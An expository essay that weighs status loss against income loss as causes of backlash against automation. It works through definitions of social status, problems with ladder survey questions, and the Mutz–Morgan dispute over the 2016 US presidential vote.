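# Status Loss and Income Loss as Causes of Backlash Against Automation

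## The two explanations of backlash against automation

Backlash against automation is the resistance that follows when machines or software take over work that people used to do. It can be physical, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in the 1810s, but in rich democracies it now mostly takes the form of votes for anti-establishment parties and demands to restrict a technology. Some researchers attribute it to workers' loss of pay and job security, and others to their loss of social status, or standing, which is a person's or group's rank in the respect or esteem of others. The cause matters for policy because governments can replace a wage with a cash payment but may have no comparable way to replace respect.

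The disagreement grew out of a puzzle about voting. Standard political economy assumes that people vote for their material interests. A worker whose income has fallen, or may soon fall, gains from redistribution (taxes and benefits that shift income towards people with less) and so should favour the parties that offer it, which are mostly on the left. Some evidence fits this prediction, including *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), which draws on surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 and reports that people more vulnerable to automation want more redistribution.

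Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, reviewed the research and concluded that its most consistent finding is that people who lose out to new technology turn against the political status quo, and towards the populist radical right in particular. Yet radical-right parties often do not support wider welfare transfers, as Jacobs (2026) points out in *What is Work For?*. They do not campaign against automation either. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that by April 2020 Donald Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets and trade or tariffs in at least 528. The pattern has carried over to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for politicians' proposals on AI and work. Compensation for workers made up 2.3% of the proposals,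 most of it from the left, while the radical right sided with the mainstream right in favour of faster adoption.

The economic model predicts that workers exposed to automation will all move to the left, yet a good number vote for the radical right. This puzzle is easy to overstate. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found exposed workers more likely to vote for right-wing populists, but also more likely to vote for the mainstream left. The link between exposure and support for redistribution is also shaky, since Gallego and a different set of co-authors found none in Spanish data.

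Loss of status is one explanation for why workers hurt by automation vote for the radical right, but there are others. Gallego and Kurer suggest that workers misidentify the source of their trouble, because technology changes workplaces slowly and out of sight, whereas immigrants and foreign competitors are visible and politicians offer simple measures against them. They describe an experiment by Rodrik and di Tella in which people became more supportive of trade protection after hearing about workers who had lost their jobs to technology. Left-wing parties may also have lost credibility as defenders of workers. Piero Stanig, who studies robots and voting, suspects that the decline of trade unions plays a part, as he told PsyPost in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Under any of these explanations, a worker angry only about pay could still vote for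 the radical right, so such a vote does not by itself show that status loss is the cause.

### How automation displaces workers

Economists who study automation look at tasks more than at whole jobs. Early computers followed explicit instructions, so employers could use them for any task they could write down as rules, such as sorting cheques, filing records or repeating a step on an assembly line. A routine worker is someone in a factory or office whose job consists largely of tasks like these. Computers did little to replace cleaners or carers, and they made many highly educated workers more productive. Since routine jobs cluster around the middle of the pay scale, employment there shrank while it grew at the top and the bottom. Economists call this process routine-biased technological change, and usually measure a worker's exposure to it by the share of routine tasks in their occupation.

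In Britain, few routine workers became unemployed as mid-skill routine jobs declined. *Distributional consequences of technological change* (Kurer and Gallego, 2019) uses household surveys to follow British workers from 1991 to 2015. Over an average of 4.8 years, 64% of routine workers stayed in routine work, 13% moved up into skilled non-routine jobs, 11% moved down into low-skilled manual jobs, 8.5% retired, and 3.4% ended up unemployed. The average age of routine workers rose over the period because fewer young people were entering these occupations. According to Gallego and Kurer, German research on industrial robots found a similar pattern: factories kept their existing workers, whose wages suffered, and hired fewer young ones.

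The evidence on pay is less settled, and each side of the dispute can find support in it. In the British data, routine workers' earnings rose as their industries invested in computing, but skilled non-routine workers gained nearly twice as much. Battisti, Dustmann and Schoenberg (2024), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, found that routine workers whose firms introduced new technology lost neither employment nor wage growth on average, and that many moved into more abstract work with training from the firm. A worker in either study might keep a job and a decent wage while seeing the occupation fall behind others, as the status-loss explanation requires.

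American studies find greater harm to workers. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) matched the text of patents to job tasks and found that labour-saving technology lowered the earnings of exposed workers in both offices and factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots reduced both jobs and real wages in the local labour markets that used them most. An explanation of the backlash that sets income aside has to account for these losses.

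AI puts more workers at risk because it learns patterns from data, without anyone having to write down the rules. Nearly all the voting research concerns workers in routine jobs, so its results may not apply to lawyers or programmers.

### Backlash, populism and the radical right

*Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) sets three conditions for backlash: it aims to return to an earlier social condition, its goals and tactics break with the accepted ones, and it has enough support to enter mainstream public debate. A broader definition suits automation better, because a call for tighter rules on AI is a form of resistance even if nobody wants to return to the past. The drawback of the broader definition is that few voters name machines as their reason for choosing a party, so researchers infer the connection from a voter's occupation or region.

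Populist parties divide society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and hold that politics should express the people's general will. *The PopuList*, a database of European parties, uses this definition (Rooduijn, Pirro and colleagues, 2023). Populism alone is not a full programme, so parties on the left and the right can both adopt it. The populist radical right combines it with nativism and authoritarianism. Nativism is the belief that a state should belong to its native group and that outsiders threaten it. Authoritarianism here means the belief that society needs strict order and severe punishment for those who break it. "Far right" is a wider label that also includes extremist parties.

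### The income-loss thesis and the status-loss thesis

The income-loss thesis holds that lost pay, lost work or material insecurity drives the backlash. *Political Machinery* (2018) applies it to the 2016 US presidential election, arguing that automation had left a sizeable part of the workforce worse off and finding that support for Trump was higher in places more exposed to robots. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) adds plausible steps between exposure and the vote. It finds that Western Europeans more exposed to robots viewed their economic conditions more negatively, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and were more inclined to support the radical right. If voters blame their losses on something other than automation, the thesis can also explain the direction of their vote.

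According to the status-loss thesis, lost or threatened status drives the backlash more than lost income does. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, a study of workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, attributes right-wing populist support to perceived relative decline and explicitly not to impoverishment. Status is a ranking, and as Ciccolini explains in *Who Is Left Behind?*, nobody can climb a ranking unless somebody else drops, whereas everyone's pay can rise at once. People also tend to regard the existing order as fair, so those who slip feel wronged. The thesis's main attraction is that it explains why they turn to the right. The radical right promises to restore the old order, while left-wing parties promise to raise the poor, which can look like a further loss of rank to someone just above the poor.

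Much of the argument between the two camps is about how to interpret insecurity. Tarik Abou-Chadi, a political scientist at Oxford, reports in Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025) that across 11 European countries, the predicted probability of a radical-right vote rises from 6% to 15% as a person's risk of unemployment goes from low to high. Being unemployed did not have the same association. Abou-Chadi takes this as a sign of threatened status. But he measures risk by the unemployment rate among people of the same occupation, age group and gender, and a high rate also gives people good reason to fear for their wages. The finding is evidence against a simple account in which hardship drives people to the radical right, but it doesn't show whether people at risk fear for their status or their income.

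### The status-loss argument in four premises

The status-loss thesis matters for policy because of an argument that runs from it to a conclusion about compensation. The argument has four premises:

1. Automation lowers or threatens workers' standing, apart from what it does to their pay.
2. Lost or threatened standing moves people to backlash.
3. It moves them more than lost income does.
4. Money does not restore standing.

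The conclusion is that cash compensation alone will not prevent the backlash. Im and Komp-Leukkunen reach a similar conclusion in an article summarised in *Automation and public support for workfare*, by the research institute IFOW. They want policies that support status and dignity as well as providing money. Kurer is more cautious and offers the weakness of traditional welfare policy as a "possible interpretation" of the results.

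Premise 1 would fail if the esteem of routine occupations had held steady while machines took over their tasks, or had fallen only where pay fell too. Little research has tested this directly. Ciccolini complains that studies of automation tend to refer to status without measuring it, while studies that do measure it mostly rely on how people feel about their own position. Those feelings are relevant because the premise covers threats to status as well as losses, but automation has to be their source. The premise would be in doubt if workers' belief that they are losing status came mainly from politicians repeatedly telling them so.

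Evidence that people vote no differently after their standing falls, or that they stop voting, would be enough to refute premise 2. A survey at one point in time can't settle this, because supporters of a party that constantly talks about national decline may come to see their own lives as declining too. Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful if the fall in standing comes before the change in vote.

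Premise 3 is a comparison, so showing that status has some effect does not establish it. The test is to measure both losses in the same people and see which better explains their behaviour. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) reports more radical-right support among people more exposed to automation in 13 Western European countries, and the association remained after controlling for status threat. This result is awkward for the premise, because if status threat were the main link between robots and votes, the association should have weakened considerably, unless the measure missed most of the status threat people felt.

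For premise 4, the contrary evidence would be displaced workers who receive generous payments and then feel respected again. Jacobs gives the premise a formal basis. Suppose that a worker earns M and that the job also provides purpose, company and status, worth N<sub>W</sub> in total. Outside the job the worker would get N<sub>NW</sub> of the same goods. If α is the value of an extra unit of income, the payment that leaves the worker no worse off is

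T* = M + (N<sub>W</sub> − N<sub>NW</sub>) / α

A government that replaces the whole wage pays M but does not compensate for the second term. That term can be small or even negative for a worker who finds as much purpose, company and status elsewhere. The formula also assigns a monetary value to every loss, so a large enough payment would always compensate the worker. It therefore supports the claim that replacing the lost wage is not enough for many workers, but not the stronger claim that no payment would be enough.

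There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Even if money cannot restore lost standing, people might be content with a good enough income in its place. The argument must therefore also show that money cannot substitute for standing. Gingrich offers some support for this, since she found that differences in compensation between countries had little effect on how workers exposed to automation voted. But the benefits may have been too small to matter.

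Without premise 3, the other three would still imply that some backlash outlasts the payments, but it might be small. Premise 4 is needed because otherwise cash could end the backlash even if status loss were its entire cause.

Income loss and status loss may both contribute to backlash at the same time. IFOW's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* interprets Gingrich's work to mean that material losses push voters to the left and status losses push them to the populist right, which would explain why some exposed workers support the left and others the populist right. Jacobs found signs of both kinds of loss in a 2026 survey of four countries. Overall, people who worked mainly for the pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But pessimism rose more steeply among those who valued their jobs for other reasons when they expected AI to harm employment in their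 industry.

Losing income may also be one way people lose standing. A wage pays for things that neighbours notice, and many people treat its size as a measure of worth. If a pay cut lowers a worker's standing, and the lower standing changes how the worker votes, both explanations are partly right. In that case, a researcher who holds standing constant to isolate the effect of income will remove part of that effect.

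## Status, relative income, job security and meaning told apart

A worker whose pay is cut can lose respect as well as money, and may also lose job security or the satisfaction of doing the job. These are separate losses, but researchers often group several of them under "status". The scope of the status-loss thesis therefore depends on which losses the term includes.

### Status as esteem

Max Weber's *Class, Status, Party*, an early twentieth-century essay that is still the starting point for most research on status, distinguishes class from status. Class is people's position in the market, meaning the property and skills they can sell and the living they get from them. Status depends on the honour their community grants them. Rich and poor people can therefore have equal status. In the American gentlemen's clubs of Weber's day, for example, a boss who played billiards with his clerk had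 to treat him as an equal. But Weber also thought that wealth nearly always brings status in the long run.

The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway (2014), in *Why Status Matters for Inequality*, defines status as inequality in honour, esteem and respect, which exists alongside inequality in resources and power. Status rests on widely shared beliefs about which types of people are worthier and more competent. These beliefs affect even people who reject them, because those people expect everyone else to apply them. In Ridgeway's example, a male manager has more influence than a woman with the same post and resources because colleagues assume he is a bit more capable. Routine workers would similarly lose status, even if their wages stayed the same, if people came to believe that anyone whose job a computer can do must have little ability.

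*The Significance of Status* (Ridgeway and Markus, 2022) describes status in this sense as a kind of reputation. It exists in other people's minds, so a person can be wrong about their own. Political scientists mostly study people's beliefs about their own status. *The Politics of Social Status* (Gidron and Hall, 2017) defines subjective social status as the respect or esteem that people believe society gives them. That belief can change even if the esteem does not, for instance if a politician convinces factory workers that educated people despise them.

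Two years later, Gidron and Hall (2019), in *Populism as a Problem of Social Integration*, defined subjective status more loosely as people's beliefs about where they stand relative to others in society, with no mention of respect. Someone who feels below average only because they earn little has low subjective status under this wording, but not necessarily under the earlier one. The status-loss thesis needs the earlier wording to keep status separate from income.

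### Relative income, insecurity and the other rewards of work

Relative income is a person's or group's place in the income distribution. Like status, it involves comparing people, but by their income. The two probably affect each other. Gidron and Hall cite evidence that people whose incomes stagnate while others' grow begin to feel that their social position has eroded. Some researchers, including Ciccolini, use income to measure status. With that measure, they cannot identify a group that has lost relative income but kept its status.

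Economic insecurity is the risk of losing a job or income, whether or not the loss happens. It belongs to the income-loss thesis. A surgeon with high income and status is still insecure if her contract ends next month.

The non-monetary value of work is everything a job provides besides pay, such as purpose, companionship, daily structure and recognition from others. Of these, only recognition is a form of status. Jacobs's formula for compensation combines status with the other rewards, so a worker could need a large payment on top of the lost wage even if they didn't care about status.

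One way to separate esteem from the other rewards is to ask whether the loss would remain if nobody else learned of it. A carpenter who no longer gets to do difficult joinery misses it even if the neighbours don't know. A loss of esteem occurs only if other people know, or the person imagines that they do.

### Whose status falls, and when

Both people and groups have status. A good foreman can have the respect of everyone on the site while the building trades as a whole lose prestige, and a mediocre lawyer benefits from the profession's reputation. Ridgeway argues that beliefs about groups largely determine how much esteem individuals get from others, especially strangers. The foreman's personal reputation may therefore count for little outside the site.

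To follow groups over time, Gidron and Hall compare a group's average answer to a survey question about status with the average for the whole country. On this measure, less educated men could lose relative status even if they all reported the same position as before, because other people reported a higher one. The men might not feel this loss, since they might never compare themselves with the people who had gained.

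An experienced decline is one that has already happened, or that people believe has happened. An expected decline is one they see coming, and it can produce anxiety even if it never happens. Status threat covers both, provided people are aware of the decline. Both differ from having low status. People at the very bottom have little left to lose, and Gidron and Hall suggest that the most anxious are those somewhat higher up, who have some standing to defend and can see what it would be like to lose it.

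Likewise, people can lose income or fear losing it. Abou-Chadi's comparison of unemployment with the risk of unemployment therefore separates experienced losses from expected ones, but it does not separate income from status.

### Why one group's gain can be another's loss

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. In a strict ranking, for example, anyone who moves up two places pushes two others down by one. Gidron and Hall call status "somewhat like a positional good" for this reason, and they apply the idea to gender. Some men's sense of their own standing depends on believing they are superior to women, and for these men equality is a loss even if their jobs, pay and treatment at work stay the same.

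But status is only partly positional. Gidron and Hall note that many men welcomed women's gains without apparent worry about their own position. People can also have equal status, as the boss and the clerk did at the billiard table. Some scholars go further and treat recognition as something a person either has or lacks. On that view, a society could in principle give it to everyone.

*An Unreliable Ladder* (Anderson, 2025) describes two ways in which sociologists rank occupations. Surveys that ask how much prestige or deference a job deserves place nurses and firefighters near the top, and can place bankers level with bricklayers. Rankings based on who marries or befriends whom place accountants and bankers high, and nurses and firefighters around the middle. Groups may also disagree about whose ranking is right. Weber observed that ethnic communities living side by side can each regard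 their own honour as the highest, until a caste system forces them into one order that everyone acknowledges.

A miner who ranks low in the country as a whole may rank high in a mining town. Automation could destroy that local ranking by closing the mine, without raising anyone else's status. A miner who wants the respect due to any citizen could also get it without anyone else losing theirs. Conflict over status is unavoidable only when people want to stay above some other group.

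### Five hard cases

The following cases show how status, relative income, job security and meaning differ. The table lists the losses in each case, assuming nothing changes beyond what the description states.

| Case | Pay | Relative income | Security | Standing | Purpose, company and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk keeps the same pay while the occupation loses prestige | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss of group status | No loss |
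| An employer dismisses a worker on full pay for life | No loss | No loss if the payment keeps up with wages | No loss | Likely loss | Loss, unless the worker finds them elsewhere |
| A worker's pay rises 10% while the average rises 30% | Gain | Loss | No loss | Loss only if others judge by income | No loss |
| A translator now only corrects machine output | Not stated | Not stated | Likely loss | Loss if clients think less of the work | Likely loss of purpose |
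| A craftsman loves his work but nobody admires him | No loss | No loss | No loss | None to lose | No loss |

The clerk is the clearest example of status loss alone. The loss is to the occupational group, and the clerk's colleagues and family may think as highly of the clerk as before. If the clerk never learns that the occupation has lost prestige, the clerk's subjective status does not change and there is no reason to expect a political effect. Status loss rarely occurs alone in practice, because an occupation that loses prestige has often become easier to replace, which also threatens pay and jobs.

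A dismissed worker who receives full pay for life loses no income but still loses colleagues and a reason to get up, and probably some esteem. How much esteem depends on how other people see the payment. A miner with a pension may have the respect of the whole town, whereas neighbours might resent a man of 35 who gets the same money for doing nothing. If the dismissed worker became angry, an observer could rule out lost income as the cause but could not tell whether it was lost esteem or lost purpose.

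The worker with the 10% rise can buy more than before, as long as prices have risen by less. If the worker started on the average wage, they now earn about 85% of the average. This need not mean a large drop in the ranking. Suppose ten people each earn 100, then nine of them go up to 110 and the tenth goes up to 310. The average is now 130, but the nine are still level with each other and have fallen behind only one person. Whether any of them loses standing depends on whom they compare themselves with and whether their community bases respect on money. They could also lose materially if the richer person bids up the price of housing, which would make this a case for the income-loss thesis.

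Most of the translator's losses depend on facts that the description leaves out. The immediate loss is probably the satisfaction of finding the right sentence. Clients who never knew how the translator worked may not notice any difference, in which case the translator's standing outside the profession would not change. The translator has good reason to expect their situation to get worse, because a better machine would need less correcting. Someone in this position might oppose AI because they fear for their income, even though the loss they have experienced so far is one of purpose.

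The craftsman's case shows that a job can have great value to the person who does it without bringing any status. If his employer gave the work to a machine but kept paying him, his status would stay the same, but he would still lose a lot. We could use Jacobs's formula to put a price on that loss.

### What the ladder question picks up

Much of the political research on subjective status relies on a single survey question. The International Social Survey Programme, which now covers 45 countries, tells respondents that some groups in society tend to be towards the top and others towards the bottom, and asks them to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 10. The question does not specify what the groups are at the top or bottom of. Gidron and Hall used it to link low subjective status to votes for the populist right.

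Researchers often confuse the international question with the MacArthur ladder, a ten-rung question popular in health research. *Examining Parents' Assessments of Objective and Subjective Social Status*, a study of families of children with cancer, gives the wording of both versions of that ladder. The national version places people with "the most money, the most education, and the most respected jobs" at the top. The community version refers only to people's standing in their community, which respondents define for themselves. Anderson found that political scientists had defended the vaguer international question by citing tests of the MacArthur ladder.

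The MacArthur ladder does not isolate respect either. In *What Does the MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Measure?*, Galvan, Payne and colleagues (2023) ran three studies of 1,310 American adults in total. They found that answers reflected economic circumstances, including income, education and housing, and, separately, social status, which they measured through people's judgements of their power, influence and standing.

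Anderson asked 36 British adults to think aloud while answering the international question. Without prompting, 26 said it was ambiguous. Income came up in 23 interviews and occupation in 17. Only 8 people mentioned anything like respect or status, even on a generous reading, and 8 mentioned happiness or intelligence. One man put himself at 3, with 1 as the top, because he was proud of his skill at work and had found happiness after a hard time. He noticed that the number did not match his finances. He resembles the craftsman in the table, and a researcher would have recorded him as having high status. Hafner Fink, Hlebec and Uhan (2025), in *Respondents' understanding of social survey questions*, also used think-aloud interviews and found that respondents were thinking of different aspects of their social and economic position.

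Larger surveys give similar results. Across 15 countries, Anderson calculated a correlation of only 0.26 between people's place on the ladder and how respectfully they felt others treated them. The ladder is not simply an income question either, since its correlation with people's own estimate of their income rank was even lower, at 0.22, though that survey used an unusual version of the scale. These correlations are low partly because people's answers to the ladder question are unstable. In most of the surveys that asked the same people twice, usually two years apart, the correlation between the two sets of answers was between 0.28 and 0.48. Random error of this kind weakens every correlation, so the true correlation between ladder position and feeling respected is probably higher than 0.26.

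When the British Election Study offered "don't know" as an answer to its question about social status, 25% of respondents chose it, compared with 5% for a question about class identity. Anderson estimates the chance of a "don't know" at 11% for a male graduate in his sixties in a lower professional or managerial job, and at 44% for a working-class woman in her thirties with school-level qualifications. Surveys without the option get a number from nearly everyone, but some of those numbers may be guesses. Guesses are likely to be most common among working-class respondents, the group whose status is in dispute.

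Gidron and Hall can reasonably argue that the ladder seems to measure more than economic position, because income, education and occupational class together explained only about 25% of the variation in people's answers. Anderson replies that the figure rose only to 29% when they added felt respect and several other characteristics, so felt respect explains little of the remaining variation. Anderson conjectures that the remainder may reflect people's detailed knowledge of their own finances, such as a debt or a rumour of redundancies, which a survey question about income would miss. If so, an association between the ladder and radical-right voting that persists after controlling for income could still be partly economic, and would be weak support for the claim that status matters more than money.

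A better question would mention respect directly. Anderson suggests asking respondents how much they agree that "people like me are respected in this country". This item is about the group, so a study of individual standing would need a different question. A study of decline would need to ask about the past or the future as well as the present.

### Whether "status" covers too much

The vagueness of the ladder is part of a wider problem. If status loss means any non-monetary loss, then any vote that wages don't explain counts as evidence for the status-loss thesis, and no result could count against it.

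Abou-Chadi's essay for Equitable Growth treats rising local rents as a threat to status, on the grounds that people who have to move may lose their neighbourhood and social circle. Abou-Chadi and colleagues used a German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, and looked at residents who had lived in one place for at least five years. Where local rents rose more, those on lower incomes became more likely to support the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland. The level of rent made no difference. This is useful evidence that people react to losses they can see coming, but its connection to esteem is much less clear. Higher rents threaten disposable income, as Abou-Chadi acknowledges, and people who move away from friends lose their company without necessarily losing anyone's respect.

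In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Status*, Cullen Hendrix doubts that anyone can separate perceived status from material interests. Hendrix gives the example of American worry about the rise of China, which a researcher may classify as wounded national pride, though some American workers also lost their jobs to Chinese competition. Hendrix is right that the same attitude can be evidence for either explanation, and this is a serious problem for studies that infer status threat from political opinions. But the two losses can still occur separately. The clerk lost prestige without losing money, and a worker who takes a secret pay cut loses only money.

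Defenders of a broad definition can answer that income, education and occupation give people their status, so someone who mentions income when answering the ladder question is naming a source of their status. Anderson points out that, by the same reasoning, the ladder would measure life satisfaction, since income contributes to that too.

The thesis is testable if a loss counts as status loss only when other people's esteem has fallen, or when the person believes it has fallen or will fall. Clerks who know that their occupation has lost prestige should then become more open to backlash, even if their pay and security have not changed. The craftsman should not become more open to it, at least on his own account, if a machine takes his work but he keeps his wage. If people like him turned out to be as angry as the clerks, loss of purpose would be a better explanation than loss of status.

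This narrower thesis explains less of the backlash. Some of what pay cannot explain may come from fear of future hardship, which fits the income-loss thesis, and some from the loss of purpose or company, which fits neither thesis. The conclusion about compensation is easier to defend than the thesis itself, because cash alone could also fail if people missed purpose or company rather than esteem.

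## Can studies separate status from income? The dispute over the 2016 US vote

Premise 3 of the status-loss argument holds that lost standing drives backlash more than lost income does. This would be hard to test even with a perfect measure of standing, because income is one source of standing. Most researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. They include both losses and check which is more closely associated with the vote. The comparison is fair only if neither loss causes the other.

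### How controlling for status can hide the effect of income

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a pay cut of $500 a month makes workers 3 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, because they worry about their bills. The cut also lowers their standing by 2 points on a ten-point scale, and each lost point makes them another 4 percentage points more likely to vote that way. The total effect of the pay cut is then

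direct effect + indirect effect = 3 + (2 × 4) = 11 percentage points

Standing is a mediator here, meaning that pay affects the vote partly by changing standing. A researcher who compares workers of equal standing will find that the pay cut adds only 3 points and may conclude that money matters little, even though preventing the pay cut would have prevented all 11 points.

A government deciding whether to prevent the cut therefore needs to know the total effect. If it plans to compensate the workers afterwards, it also needs to know whether the money would restore their standing, which none of these numbers shows.

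The estimate for standing can also be wrong because of a confounder, which is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose that pay cuts are equally common everywhere, but some of the workers live in declining towns. This lowers their standing and also turns them towards the radical right for other reasons, such as a closed hospital. A researcher who ignores the towns will attribute some of their effect to standing, and might estimate 6 percentage points per lost point of standing when the truth is 4. The estimated indirect effect is then 12. Since the total is still 11, the estimated direct effect is −1, as if pay cuts put people off the radical right.

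Poor measurement has the opposite result. If people partly guess when a survey asks about their standing, as many do with the ladder question, holding their answers constant removes only some of the indirect effect. The estimate for pay then falls between 3 and 11. A real survey may well have both problems, so a reader can't tell from the regression alone which explanation it supports.

### Mutz's panel of American voters

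Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, dealt with some of these problems by following the same people over time. Just over 1,200 Americans answered the same questions in October 2012, when Mitt Romney was the Republican candidate, and in October 2016, when Donald Trump was. The study is about race and foreign competition, not automation, but it matters here because Mutz tested both explanations on the same voters and reached an unusually firm conclusion.

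Mutz measured hardship by changes in household income, whether people were looking for work, whether they thought their finances had improved, and whether they thought trade had helped or hurt their family. She added the unemployment rate, median income and share of manufacturing jobs in each person's zip code.

Status threat was harder to measure, because the panel had no repeated question about it. Mutz relied partly on social dominance orientation, a short set of questions about whether people prefer hierarchy or equality between groups. Earlier research had found that people score higher when they feel their group's position is under threat. She also used people's opinions on trade, immigration and China, and how far they thought each candidate's views were from their own.

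The table gives her main estimates for personal hardship and social dominance. Warmth is the gap between people's ratings of the Republican and Democratic candidates. The rows use different scales, so the sizes of the estimates cannot be compared across rows. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely if there were no association.

| Change from 2012 to 2016 | Warmth towards the Republican | Voting Republican |
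|---|---|---|
| Higher household income | −0.004 | −0.052 |
| Looking for work | 0.006 | −0.692 |
| Better personal finances | −0.032 | −0.025 |
| Trade seen as better for the family | −0.303 | 0.104 |
| Higher social dominance orientation | 0.184* | 0.276* |

Mutz detected no greater shift towards Trump among people whose finances had worsened, but did detect one among people whose support for group hierarchy, or social dominance, had grown. The average rise in social dominance was small, however, and Mutz estimates that it added only about 1 percentage point to the probability of a Republican vote. The candidates' changed positions on trade added nearly 5 points, and their positions on China added roughly half as much. Immigration reduced Trump's support overall. Most of the case for status threat therefore depends on treating opposition to trade as a sign of it.

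Mutz also analysed a separate survey of 3,214 people from October 2016. Worry about paying for retirement, medical care or education did not predict support for Trump, but respondents were more likely to support him if they believed that whites, Christians and men faced more discrimination than minorities, Muslims and women did. People without a college degree were also more likely to support Trump. This gap hardly changed when Mutz held the economic measures constant, but nearly disappeared when she held the status measures constant.

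### What a fixed-effects model can show

For warmth towards the candidates, Mutz used a fixed-effects model, which compares each person in 2016 with the same person in 2012. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results*, explain that such models remove confounding by stable traits because they draw only on changes within each person. Traits such as race or upbringing cancel out as long as their influence on the vote also stays the same. This is an advantage over a single survey, in which people with high and low social dominance may differ in many other ways.

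The model does not remove the influence of other things that changed over the same four years. It also does not establish whether people's views or their support for Trump changed first. Someone might warm to Trump for an unrelated reason and then adopt his supporters' views about which groups should be on top. Mutz acknowledges this possibility for social dominance and leaves open whether it is more plausible than her own explanation.

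Four years is also a short time in which to detect economic decline. A man who lost a factory job in 2003 and never earned as much again might show no change in income between 2012 and 2016. Mutz notes that the great fall in American manufacturing employment came in the first decade of the century. Her local measures can miss these earlier losses, because a town whose factories have all closed has a low share of manufacturing jobs. Jacobs and Kayser (2025), in *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, also point out that she studied a single election. They measured long-term loss by comparing people's occupations with their parents', and found that downward mobility predicted far-right voting in 11 European countries. But a lower-ranked occupation usually brings less pay as well as less esteem, so this measure does not separate income from status.

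### Morgan's reanalysis

In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the sociologist Stephen Morgan used Mutz's data and reached a different conclusion. He accepted most of her measurements but disagreed about what they measured. He classified opinions on trade and China as material interests rather than status threat, and added people's view of the national economy. He put immigration, isolationism and fear of terrorism into an intermediate group that might reflect either material interests or views on foreign policy.

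Morgan then repeated the analysis of the education gap. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely people without a degree were to choose Trump over Clinton after holding different sets of variables constant. Morgan preferred the version in the middle column. The right-hand column uses the whole sample and holds party identification constant, as Mutz did.

| Held constant | White respondents, ignoring party | All respondents, same party identification |
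|---|---|---|
| Background only | 24.2 | 8.4 |
| Background and material interests | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Background, material interests, immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Background and status threat | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Morgan calls the contest between status threat and material interests "probably a tie". Mutz objected to leaving out minority voters and party identification, but the right-hand column shows that the tie does not depend on either omission. Morgan gets a tie only by counting immigration and foreign policy as material interests. Without them, status threat accounts for more of the gap than material interests do, even after Morgan removes trade and China from status threat.

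Morgan's result was stronger in the panel data. Seven material variables accounted for 8.5% of the variation in how people's warmth towards the candidates changed, while social dominance and immigration together accounted for 3.5%. But each total comes mostly from one disputed variable. People's view of the national economy accounted for 7.9% on its own, and immigration for 3.1%. The least ambiguous measures on each side, change in household income and social dominance, accounted for only 0.2% and 0.5%.

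One of Morgan's results does favour a personal economic motive. People who came to think that trade had hurt their family warmed to the Republican candidate, even when Morgan held immigration views and social dominance constant. The coefficient was −0.29, almost the same as Mutz's −0.303, but Morgan's simpler model estimated it more precisely. Mutz's estimate narrowly missed statistical significance, and she wrote that the perceived effect of trade on family finances "made no difference". That claim was too strong for warmth towards the candidate, although her estimate for the vote points in the opposite direction. However, people may have blamed trade for their troubles because Trump told them to.

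Morgan found a more basic problem with the vote results. Mutz had described her model of vote choice as a fixed-effects model, but her code ran an ordinary regression on the pooled answers from both years. This regression does not cancel out stable differences between people, which is the main advantage of following the same people over time, and it did not include race or education. Morgan could not estimate a fixed-effects model because only 51 people in the sample had switched parties, 25 from Obama to Trump and 26 from Romney to Clinton.

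### Mutz's reply and Morgan's rejoinder

Mutz (2018) conceded in *Response to Morgan* that she had described the vote model poorly. She explained that a fixed-effects version would have dropped everyone who voted the same way twice, and she wanted to compare those people with those who switched. This aim is reasonable, but it means her best evidence concerns feelings about the candidates rather than votes.

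Mutz defended the rest of her analysis. She argued that views of the national economy mostly reflect which party people support, and flip almost overnight when the presidency changes hands. If so, much of Morgan's 8.5% reflects party loyalty. Mutz also pointed out that most people thought the economy had improved between 2012 and 2016, so economic voting should have helped Clinton on balance. Both Morgan and Mutz classed support for the social safety net as a material interest, but Mutz noted that people who wanted a more generous safety net were less likely to support Trump, which is odd if his voters were seeking relief from their own hardship.

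Morgan and Mutz also disagreed about people whose incomes stayed low. Of the 55 voters in the panel with household incomes between $20,000 and $24,999 in 2012, Morgan counted 28 who had moved up at least one bracket four years later, 6 who had moved down, and 21 who had stayed in the same bracket. He argued that a fixed-effects model ignores those 21, though they might be the most frustrated. Mutz replied that they still serve as a comparison for the people whose incomes changed. She is right about models that include a term for the year, as hers does. Her model also included a test of whether people with low incomes in 2012 later moved towards Trump more than others did, and the results showed no clear sign of this.

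Morgan's rejoinder, which a statistics blog quotes in *Continuing discussion of status threat and presidential elections*, concerned the social dominance result. Let *x* be a person's social dominance score and *y* their warmth towards the Republican. Leaving out the other variables, Mutz's model amounts to

y<sub>2016</sub> − y<sub>2012</sub> = a + b(x<sub>2016</sub> − x<sub>2012</sub>) + c·x<sub>2012</sub>

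The right-hand side equals a + b·x<sub>2016</sub> − (b − c)·x<sub>2012</sub>, so b is the effect of social dominance in 2016 and b − c is its effect in 2012. Mutz estimated b at 0.184 and c at −0.022, which makes the effect 0.184 in 2016 and 0.206 in 2012. Social dominance was no more closely tied to support for Trump than to support for Romney.

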